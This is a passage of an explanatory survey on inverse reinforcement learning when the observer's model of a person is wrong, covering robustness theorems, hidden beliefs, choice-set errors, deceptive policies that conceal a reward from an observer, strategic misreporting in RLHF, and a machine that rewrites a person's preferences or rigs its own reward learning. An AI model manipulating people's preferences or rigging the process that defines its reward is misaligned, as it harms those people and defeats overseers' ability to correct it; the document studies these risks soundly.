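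The observer could not tell from the record that the assumed model is wrong, and more data would only make them more confident. The behaviour passes the only check for state-only rewards available in the corridor, since the log-odds in B (1) equal the sum of those in A (−2) and C (3).

### What it means to tolerate an error

Every simple model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a mathematical framework for this question. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the rule by which the person really acts. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and settles on some reward R′ that would explain it, so that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions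 hold:

1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the rewards R′ and R are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
3. Any two rewards that give the same policy under f are equivalent.
4. f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The second condition excludes behaviour that is impossible under the model, because different algorithms may respond to it differently. The third requires that a correct model lead to a reward equivalent to the true one. Without it, a model that predicts the same policy for two very different rewards could count as robust merely because real people never produce that policy.

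Skalse and Abate derive a test from this definition. If f meets the third condition, it is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and, for every reward R, g predicts the behaviour that f predicts for some reward equivalent to R. One can therefore find every harmless error by replacing each reward given to f with an equivalent one.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The test explains why, for the two noisy models, an error in the noise level is the only error that always leaves the recovered ranking correct (Theorem 57 for the Boltzmann-rational model and Theorem 59 for maximum causal entropy). Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Of these changes, only multiplication affects the policy that either model predicts, and it has the same effect as changing the noise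 level.

We have reason to expect something similar of other noisy models. Suppose a model's policy changes continuously with the reward but does not depend on the reward's scale. Shrinking any reward towards zero then leaves the policy unchanged, but by continuity the policy must also approach the one for the zero reward, so every reward must produce that same policy. A useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale for at least some rewards. Because scale does not affect the ranking, this leaves some room for harmless error.

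The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more misspecification if the observer needs only the optimal policies. By Theorem 56, it recovers them for every reward if and only if the person takes each action with positive probability and the most likely actions in each state are always the optimal ones. Beyond that, how often the person takes the other actions doesn't matter.

Two people with different rewards can behave identically if each takes the worse action 10% of the time, whatever is at stake. If their rewards in cells A, B and C are (0, 0, 1) and (0, −5, 1), and γ = 0.9, both go right 90% of the time in every cell. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 concludes that going left loses log 9, or about 2.2 units, in every cell. From this the observer infers the correct optimal policy for both people. The observer also infers that walking from A to C and then pacing between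 C and B is better for both than staying in A, because the discounted values relative to acting optimally are about −9 and −22. This is correct for the first person, but the second would be better off staying in A.

A maximum causal entropy chooser can fail even the weaker requirement. The traveller who allows for missed connections may usually take the direct train, although a traveller who never made mistakes would do better by changing trains. An observer who assumes the traveller plans as if they will never make a mistake would infer that the direct train is better for everyone. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe which errors still allow the causal entropy model to recover the optimal policies.

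The optimal model tolerates no error (Theorem 58). Suppose the observer believes that the person shows every optimal action, but for some reward the person shows a different set of actions. The observer then infers a reward for which those actions are optimal, and so gets the optimal policies wrong. If the observer instead allows the person to leave out some optimal actions, the model already fails the third condition.

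These theorems require the inference to work for every reward the person might have. A model that doesn't meet this requirement can still give the right answer about a particular person, but the observer has no guarantee that it will.

### The wrong dynamics or discount factor

The short-sighted person differed from the assumed model only in the discount factor. According to Theorem 63, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to the wrong reward being inferred if potential shaping leaves the model's policies unchanged and the person's actions have some effect on where they go. Theorem 62 is the corresponding result for errors in the dynamics, and it applies to models whose policies S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. Both theorems cover all three standard models, and both hold even if the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies.

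The proof builds on the earlier results about transfer. Suppose the observer assumes dynamics τ₁, the true dynamics are τ₂, and we compare the inferred reward with the true one under dynamics τ₃. If τ₃ differs from τ₁, the assumed model is too ambiguous for use under τ₃ even when it is correct, which violates the third condition. If τ₃ equals τ₁, it differs from τ₂, so the person's real behaviour contains too little information to determine what is optimal under τ₃, and a false model cannot supply the rest. The argument for discount factors is the same.

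A small error in an assumed parameter, such as the discount factor, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures this error with a STARC distance, which reflects how differently two rewards rank policies. Theorems 73 and 74 in Skalse and Abate's later, longer paper state that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, even if the assumed and true values are almost equal. An observer could guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by ignoring the behaviour and assuming the person is indifferent to everything. Skalse and Abate find the result for discount factors especially surprising, because reinforcement learning researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

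An error in the assumed dynamics can be ordinary. Suppose a person's rewards for A, B and C are (0, 0, 1), but one in a hundred attempts to go right from B ends in a fall with a reward of −1,000. The person stays in C if they start there but turns back at B. An observer who does not know about the falls and considers only rewards that depend on the state must conclude that A is at least as good as C. If someone later installed a handrail that prevented falls, the inferred reward would still give a machine no reason to help the person reach C.

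The theorems matter less for imitation. If a machine plans in the same environment with the inferred reward and the same false dynamics and discount factor, it reproduces the observed behaviour because the errors cancel. This stops working when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward to answer a new question, such as whether the person would like the lift.

Like the transfer theorems behind them, Theorems 62 and 73 may not apply if the reward can depend only on the state and the action. Even then, the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the right ranking only if the error in the dynamics has the same effect as a change in β for each possible reward, and there is little reason to expect that. The observer knew that the short-sighted person's reward depended only on the cell, but still got the wrong answer.

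### Putting things off

People may not have a single discount factor for the observer to get right. Many psychological studies suggest that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, so the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Someone who discounts this way can plan to start work tomorrow, then postpone it again when tomorrow comes.

In a blog post on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans simulate inference for a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Working on it lowers her reward by 1 unit, and finishing it brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly each day she delays. A perfectly rational person would therefore do the work on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the last day.

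One simulated observer assumed that Alice acted optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that finishing the paper wasn't worth the work to her. When she finished it after all, the observer attributed the whole sequence to a lot of noise, and its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting value. A second observer, which allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

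Alice also fails the condition in Theorem 56, because on most days her most likely action is to wait, which is not the best action under the reward she is supposed to have. Noise that only makes good actions less frequent can be harmless, unlike a bias that makes a bad action the most likely one.

### Almost the right behaviour

A model that is wrong in unknown ways but always predicts nearly the right policy is safe only if it predicts sufficiently different policies for sufficiently different rewards. Skalse and Abate call the true model g a δ-perturbation of the assumed model f if their policies for the same reward are never more than δ apart. By Theorem 71, the error in the inferred reward stays within ε for every such g if and only if f gives policies more than δ apart to any two rewards more than ε apart. Otherwise, a deviation of at most δ could make a person with one reward look like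 a person with a reward more than ε away.

By Theorem 72, no continuous behavioural model has this property for any δ above zero and any ε below 1, which is the largest possible distance. The corridor example shows why. One person has rewards (0, 0, 0.01) and another has (0, 0, −0.01), and both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first goes right in B 50.4% of the time and the second 49.8%, and the differences in A and C are smaller still. But the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. A habit that shifted the first person's choices by less than one percentage point would be enough to make that person's behaviour identical to the second's.

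Skalse and Abate note that their proof of Theorem 72 relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely both as real preferences and as the output of a learning algorithm. This makes the theorem weaker than the results about dynamics and discounting, where every reward has a misleading alternative.

Requiring every candidate reward to have some minimum size does not solve the problem (Theorem 84). Adding 1 to every reward in the example gives (1, 1, 1.01) and (1, 1, 0.99). Neither is small, and the behaviour is the same as before. The minimum has to apply to the part of the reward that affects choices, which is what remains after removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution. That part also needs an upper limit, since two people with very strong preferences may both go right almost every time for different reasons. With both limits, small enough deviations from either noisy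 model cause only small errors, although the deviations may have to be very small.

Worst-case theorems also do not establish how large a typical error is. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that the error shrank as the observer's model improved, and Hong and colleagues proved a stability theorem under stronger assumptions.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the inferred reward is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal but mispredicts two days, perhaps because it is wrong about when the person rests, scores 98%. Selecting the more accurate model would therefore give the false reward, and a machine using it would keep the person at the boring task even if there were a shortcut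 to the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans are not reassured by the objection, which they accept as reasonable, that a model with the right goal should also predict details of how the person works and so eventually predict better than its rivals. They give an example from the study of language, where models based on short sequences of words had predicted text better than models built around the tree structure of grammar, although linguistic theory favours the trees.

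### Beliefs and desires

An observer who knows the environment perfectly can still assume the wrong dynamics, because people act on what they expect to happen. If the floor in B were safe but the person mistakenly thought they might fall, they would turn back just as they did when the danger was real. The observer therefore has to know what the person believes about the environment, and actions do not show this directly.

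A single choice usually fits many combinations of belief and desire. Suppose someone can walk away with nothing or press a button that may deliver a prize. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and press it 73% of the time, they assign pressing an expected value of 1. That value is the probability they assign to getting the prize multiplied by how much they value it, and their behaviour does not reveal either factor.

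| Believed chance of a prize | Value of the prize to the person | Expected value if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |

If a press now costs 3 units and a machine knows that the true chance is 50%, it should press the button for the second and third people but not for the first. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the true chance would infer that all three value the prize at 2 units, so a machine relying on that inference would never press.

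Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew its opening hours would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone else takes a drug widely known to be ineffective, perhaps because they believe it works, picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference. An observer can also underestimate what a person knows, in which case an excellent plan may look irrational.

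In another of their examples, a person keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, and an algorithm that records keystrokes might infer that they want to reset passwords. Modelling the person as having limited information would not easily correct this error, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

The trade-off between belief and desire suggests fixing one of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows what an agent is trying to maximise and that the agent maximises it perfectly. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The paper then examines whether the observer can predict the agent's decisions in a new environment.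 It focuses on AI systems, but the argument applies to anyone who acts on a causal model of the world.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the share of patients with a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have normal pressure. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients whose pressure has been made normal by another drug. The data cover outcomes for patients whose pressure is normal without that drug, but not how the other 60% would respond to treatment if the drug changed their pressure.

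| Treatment | Normal pressure, good outcome | Normal pressure, bad outcome | Possible share of good outcomes if everyone's pressure is set to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges come from assuming that the other 60% would all do badly or all do well. They overlap, so the agent might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both predict the data exactly. In one, the success rate after the change is 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. In the other, it is 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The agent's perceived advantage for treatment 1 can lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

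Their Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into an exact condition. Let Y be the outcome, between 0 and 1, and let the change set a variable Z to the value z. When the agent has no other information about the case, an observer can rule out decision d′ if and only if some alternative d satisfies

E_d[ Y · 1(Z = z) ] > E_d′[ Y · 1(Z = z) ] + P_d′(Z ≠ z)

where 1(Z = z) equals 1 when Z already has that value and 0 otherwise. The left side is the worst that d could do after the change, and the right side is the best that d′ could do. The condition is easier to meet when Z usually has the value z already. If 95% of patients had normal pressure, and the treatments succeeded for 80% and 60% of them, the worst case for the better one would be 76% and the best case for the other 62%. The agent would then certainly choose the better one.

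Data from several environments can tighten the bounds (Theorem 2). If the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, its behaviour does not rule out any decision (Theorem 3). Telling the agent more about the new environment helps, but not always enough to rule out a decision. For example, when the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rises from 40% to 90% in an older population, Bellot and colleagues' bound still does not exclude either treatment.

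Some of an agent's beliefs can never be inferred from its behaviour, such as whether a patient would have had a different outcome as a member of another social group. Unfairness is often defined as such a difference. The possible values of the difference the agent perceives always span a range of width 1 that includes zero (Theorem 5), so no one could establish from a record of decisions that the agent regards them as unfair.

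The example depends on strong assumptions, and Bellot and colleagues calculate the effect of relaxing them. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit on the perceived advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent instead pursues its own goal, which it meets in at least 90% of the cases that the observer counts as good, the limit falls to −0.64. With no known connection between the two goals, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value. An observer who must also infer the goal is therefore worse off than any of these bounds suggest.

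### Options the person did not have

A choice reveals a preference only among the actions the person could have taken. Steinhardt and Evans note that an observer who wrongly believes someone is capable of an action may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to take it. A pilot who is attacked may also hit back by reflex, and an algorithm that records the blow as a chosen action relies on a contestable assumption about what went on in the pilot's mind.

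*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) systematically studies errors about which options a person was choosing between. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

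They simulated a person who demonstrated a path across a 20 × 20 grid containing lava and a goal. The person chose the best path from a limited set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative.

| Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Mean regret |
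|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the error often did not change the robot's best path. The first two means are exact opposites because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would choose the same path from either set. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

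The last row contains the dangerous cases, with a regret of up to 24.7. Suppose the person can take only two long paths through a lot of lava, and chooses the slightly less bad one. If the robot's set contains that path and otherwise only shorter ones with less lava, the person seems to have chosen the worst path. The robot infers that they like both lava and long paths, the opposite of the truth. If its set had also included the path the person rejected, the robot would have had some evidence that they dislike lava.

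In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people plausibly do. The robot also considered one path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this single mismatch produced a badly wrong estimate and a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options. The mean of −0.04 is weak support, since regret in those trials had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The better reason is that a set containing all the person's real options will normally include something worse than what they chose, which prevents the complete reversal. A robot can also detect some of its errors directly, because if the person does something it had considered impossible, its assumed set must be wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

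## Adversarial behaviour, tasks and influence

An opponent who wants the inference to fail can do more damage than a person who makes an honest mistake, such as a shopper who overlooks the cheaper pack of peanuts. Work on IRL uses "adversarial" for four different threats. A person's bias may be the worst possible one for the data at hand. Someone may choose tasks in which the machine will fail. The person may hide or misstate what they want. Or the machine may change the person and then treat the new behaviour as evidence of what they want.

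"Adversarial IRL" is also the name of a training method unrelated to adversarial behaviour, tasks or influence. In such methods, one part of a program learns to distinguish an expert's actions from a machine's, while another adjusts the machine's policy until its actions resemble the expert's. Rawat and Rust explain that the reward learned by the basic version depends on the dynamics used in training, so it can fail in a new environment. A later version by Justin Fu and colleagues therefore learns a separate potential-shaping term to absorb that dependence.

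### A bias built around the data

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how wrong the inferred reward can be if the assumed model of the person is almost right. Their observer describes the reward by unknown parameters θ and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actions. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

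Their Theorem 2 applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour. For each of these, there is a demonstrator whose KL divergence from the model is as small as we like, in every state and for every reward, yet the observer's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The theorem also rules out bad luck as the cause, because every recorded action is the one the demonstrator was most likely to take. (The proof really supports half of the largest distance, or a quarter of the largest squared distance. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the observer infers 0.5, the error can't exceed 0.5.)

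Their example is a single decision, like setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The reward for setting a is

r(a; θ) = a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ)

with θ between 0 and 1. If θ is near 0, the reward is close to 1 − a, so low settings are best. If θ is near 1, it is close to a, so high settings are best. Under the assumed model, the person chooses each setting with probability proportional to exp(r). The real demonstrator does the same, with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, settings inside a tiny window are a billion times more likely than the model predicts.

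Suppose that the true θ is 0.0005, the window surrounds 0.99, and the observer sees one choice, which is 0.99. Under the assumed model, this choice is most probable if θ is close to 1, so the observer is wrong by almost the entire range. If the window is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence is only about 0.012. A narrower window makes the divergence smaller still, but the observer who sees 0.99 makes the same mistake. (Hong and colleagues place the choice at exactly 1, where the formula gives zero reward for every θ below 1, so a point just inside works better.)

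The other 1,699 choices would correct the mistake. On average, an ordinary choice by this demonstrator favours θ near 0 over θ near 1 by 0.16 in log-likelihood, while the choice of 0.99 favours θ near 1 by 0.98, so about six ordinary choices cancel it. The theorem covers longer records only because the proof constructs the demonstrator after the record is given, with a window around each recorded action. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

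### When a better model gives a better reward

Theorem 3 is their reply. Write θ∗ for the true parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL divergence of the true policy from the assumed one ]

The average on the left is over possible records, while the average on the right is over the states the person visits, and only for their true reward. A model can therefore be badly wrong about states the person never visits without weakening the bound.

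The theorem requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Such a curve has at most one peak, so an action that has started to become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again as θ rises further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The sharper the bend, the less a small error in the model moves the peak.

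The error limit depends heavily on the constant c. For a Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 between two options whose values differ by θ, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If |θ| is at most 1, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error to about 0.3. If |θ| can be as large as 5, c is below 0.007 and the same divergence limits the typical error only to about 1.7, because people with strong preferences make few informative mistakes.

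Log-concavity can fail even on a 3 × 3 grid. In Hong and colleagues' example, going up from the centre is worth max(θ, 10 − θ) and is the best action only if θ is at most 4 or at least 6. Someone who goes up might therefore have a θ near 0 or near 10. The same can happen in other planning problems, because an action's value includes the value of the best option available next, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex.

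The likelihood is flat in directions where changing θ leaves behaviour unchanged. If the parameters of the 80% walker's reward included potential shaping, c would be zero and the bound infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the data determine θ uniquely. Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, but with this assumption Hong and colleagues can bound the effect by a multiple of the error, and their experiments support that result. More accurate models of people do lead to more accurate inferred rewards, but only once something else has removed the ambiguity in θ.

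### Tasks set by an opponent

Amin and Singh's observer could choose which environments to watch the person in. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give that choice to an opponent. The person brings the same unknown reward to every task, and each task adds a known reward of its own. A car might receive points for parallel parking, for example, while its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbours. Each round goes as follows:

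1. The opponent sets an environment and a task reward.
2. The machine proposes a policy.
3. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, judged by the two rewards together, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person shows nothing.

The opponent can stop the machine from identifying the reward by setting the same task every time, but the machine can then copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes. To cause another mistake, the opponent has to set a task in which the machine's uncertainty about the reward can lead it to choose wrongly, and the person's correction then reduces that uncertainty.

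Amin and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the number of mistakes. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, of candidate rewards and acts as if the one at the centre were true. When it makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy scores more than ε higher than the machine's own policy under the true reward, but no higher under the central reward. The candidates that give the demonstrated policy a smaller advantage than the central reward does all lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The machine discards them and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

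With d unknown rewards, each cut divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). No cut removes a candidate within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate, so the volume can't shrink forever. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the machine makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, which is of order d² log(d/ε). In the corridor, setting the reward in A to zero leaves two unknowns. With ε = 0.1, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, the machine makes at most 48 mistakes. For a maze with 49 cells, the limit is about 26,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, d is the number of features, however many cells there are.

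Every algorithm makes at least order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. The opponent can test one unknown at a time and set the task reward so that both answers are equally likely. The machine then errs about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for that unknown. A machine that chose its own tasks could test all the unknowns at once, as Amin and Singh's observer did, and avoid the factor d.

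The bound limits how many mistakes the machine makes, but not when it makes them or how much harm they do. A machine that has passed a thousand easy tasks may still have nearly all its mistakes to make. The bound also assumes that the person is a perfect optimiser who notices every serious failure. Amin and colleagues suggest that a failure the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. This is easier to accept for a minor failure, such as a badly parked car, than for a diet that does harm over twenty years.

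### Hiding a reward from an observer

Forest rangers patrol where the animals are, so poachers who watch the patrols can learn where to hunt. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that patrolling more randomly gives no protection against an observer who knows the patrol policy exactly and applies maximum causal entropy IRL. The most random policy that still earns a required minimum reward is the maximum causal entropy policy for the rangers' reward function multiplied by a positive number. The observer therefore recovers the rangers' ranking of all policies whenever the required minimum exceeds what a purely random patrol would earn.

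In the corridor, someone who likes walking right could do so 55% of the time instead of 80%, but this would change only the scale of the inferred reward. The extra randomness would, however, slow the inference, because an observer needs about 400 visits to a cell before a rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50%, compared with about 11 visits for a rate of 80%.

Misleading the observer works better than adding noise. Chirra and colleagues give the agent an incentive to take poor routes, while still requiring a minimum total reward, so that those routes look valuable. In their tests, this concealed the reward better than earlier methods did, and it also worked against two kinds of observer that accounted for possible deception.

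Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, distinguish three aims a deceiver might have: to make the observer believe some falsehood, no matter which, a particular falsehood, or that a true and a false goal explain the behaviour equally well. In a simulated network-defence problem, the agents achieved all three aims while keeping at least 98% of the reward they could have earned without deception.

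That figure is hard to interpret, because the percentage changes if we add a constant to every reward. Suppose someone in the corridor with a wall between B and C has a reward of 51 in A and 50 in B, and starts in B. Moving to A is worth 509. Staying in B to hide the preference for A is worth 500, which is also 98% of the best. If we subtract 50 from both rewards, the preference is the same, but moving is worth 9 and staying is worth nothing. Either way, the deception loses 9 units of reward, which is the whole difference between this person's best and worst options.

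Radar research frames the problem in economic terms. A radar that adapts to its targets reveals its priorities, and an enemy who learns them can jam it. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes deliberately suboptimal responses that disrupt the enemy's attempt to reconstruct those priorities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains the idea using inequalities that choices must satisfy if they maximise some utility. The radar gives up a little performance so that its choices only just satisfy the inequalities for its true utility, which makes that utility look like a poor explanation of its behaviour.

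An observer who expects to be misled is a harder case, which the 2022 paper leaves for later work. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that learns over repeated encounters. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) keeps the observer passive and examines how well an agent can hide its destination while staying near its planned path and arriving on time.

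In all this work, people choose their actions partly to influence what the observer believes. Ignoring this motive leaves the observer with a misspecified model, but allowing for it means considering more planners, so more rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Misstating preferences to get a better result

People can have reason to mislead an observer even when the observer isn't an adversary. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran a randomised trial in which 750 people used a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour in this way on real platforms.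 Some ignore songs they like because they don't want to hear too many similar ones.

Such a listener may be perfectly rational and have no wish to deceive anyone. But an algorithm that treats each choice as a response to the song alone will infer that they dislike the song. If the platform changes its algorithm, the listener may behave differently even though their taste in music is the same.

Money can also give people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) considers a person who already prefers the sustainable option, in a scheme that tailors incentives to people's apparent preferences. This person may gain by imitating someone who needs more persuasion. Because the imitation is consistent, the record of their choices looks like honest behaviour by someone with different preferences.

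The problem becomes more serious when one machine learns from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm fits a reward to their answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that with one existing method, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, that person gains influence over everything else by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

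Any method that removes every incentive to misreport can also reduce welfare, in the worst case achieving only 1/k of the best possible average for a group of k people. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that such a method must always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that combines cautious estimates with the median of the group's inferred rewards, since exaggerating an already extreme view barely moves a median. Under further assumptions about the data and the available policies, the incentive to misreport shrinks towards zero as each person answers more questions.

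### A machine that changes the person

Someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, and the advertiser's algorithm infers that they really wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) use this example in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on planners and rewards, to introduce a more general problem. A machine that both infers a reward and acts on it may do best by making the person easier to please.

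In their model, the machine can leave the person alone or override them, which turns them into a perfect maximiser of some other reward Rᵃ. The machine is almost sure that the person's true reward is R, whatever it does to them. But it gives a small probability ε to a "twisted" reward, which equals R if the machine leaves the person alone and Rᵃ if it overrides them. The overridden behaviour fits this hypothesis perfectly. Overriding the person is then worth

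ε V∗(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) V(R)

where V∗(Rᵃ) is the best achievable value under Rᵃ, and V(R) is the value, by the original reward, of how the person now behaves.

Suppose a person who is left alone achieves a value of 10. The machine could give them a craving for a jingle that the machine can play all day. Satisfying the craving has a value of 100 by the craving's own standard, and the person loses only a little of what they originally wanted.

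| Machine's choice | Value if R is right (99%) | Value if the twisted reward is right (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Instil the craving | 9.5 | 100 | 10.4 |

The machine instils the craving, although it assigns a 99% probability to this making the person worse off. Observing the person afterwards wouldn't correct the machine, since both hypotheses predict that the person will seek out the jingle.

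If the person is imperfectly rational, the machine takes control of them even without the twisted reward. Suppose they achieve only 8 of a possible 10 units of their own reward when left alone. The machine can gain the other 2 by turning them into a perfect maximiser of that reward.

Current systems offer a mild parallel. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined preference models, which score an AI assistant's answers during training. These models sometimes gave a higher score to an answer that could disempower the user, for example by making a value judgement on the user's behalf, even when an alternative without this risk was available. They showed no strong general preference for such answers, but the paper warns that standard training may not reliably reduce the problem if the data mostly record people's satisfaction in the moment.

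### What would block the override

A smaller ε helps less than one might expect. In the jingle example, the machine gains by instilling the craving whenever ε is above about 0.55%. The machine can also choose which craving to instil, and if it finds one worth 1,000 with the same downside, the threshold falls to about 0.05%.

Limiting the value of any instilled reward to 10 would make the override a bad choice, since 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 9.5 is only about 9.5. But this requires a common scale for the old and new rewards, which behaviour alone doesn't provide if the noise level is unknown. It also doesn't help the person who achieves 8 out of 10.

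A more direct solution is to stop the machine's actions from affecting which reward counts. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. If the answer is "banker", the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker. If it is "doctor", the child gets a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable. If the parents are certain to give the same answer but the child doesn't know which, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change, and the process is uninfluenceable.

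An agent can still manipulate a learning process even if it can't shift the expected outcome. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

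If the reward were a fact about the person before the machine intervened, the machine would ignore the value of 100, compare 9.5 with 10, and leave them alone. Armstrong and colleagues describe how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward it would have produced if the machine had followed a fixed default policy. The machine then has to predict what the person would have done under that policy. Even with a perfect prediction, the usual ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour would remain. This method also would not protect the imperfect person, because taking control of them does raise their value by their original reward. An objection to that override would have to rest on a concept of mental integrity or self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge their framework lacks.

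Holding on to the original reward is also questionable when people change for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. A system that maximises his initial reward will leave him alone, but would keep him a believer if he started as one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing.

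*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. To enforce these limits, the system has to measure preferences, which raises the identifiability problem again. If it measures them only through choices in one environment, it could turn someone who likes walking right into someone who values being in C without detecting any change, because both kinds of person go right four times out of five.

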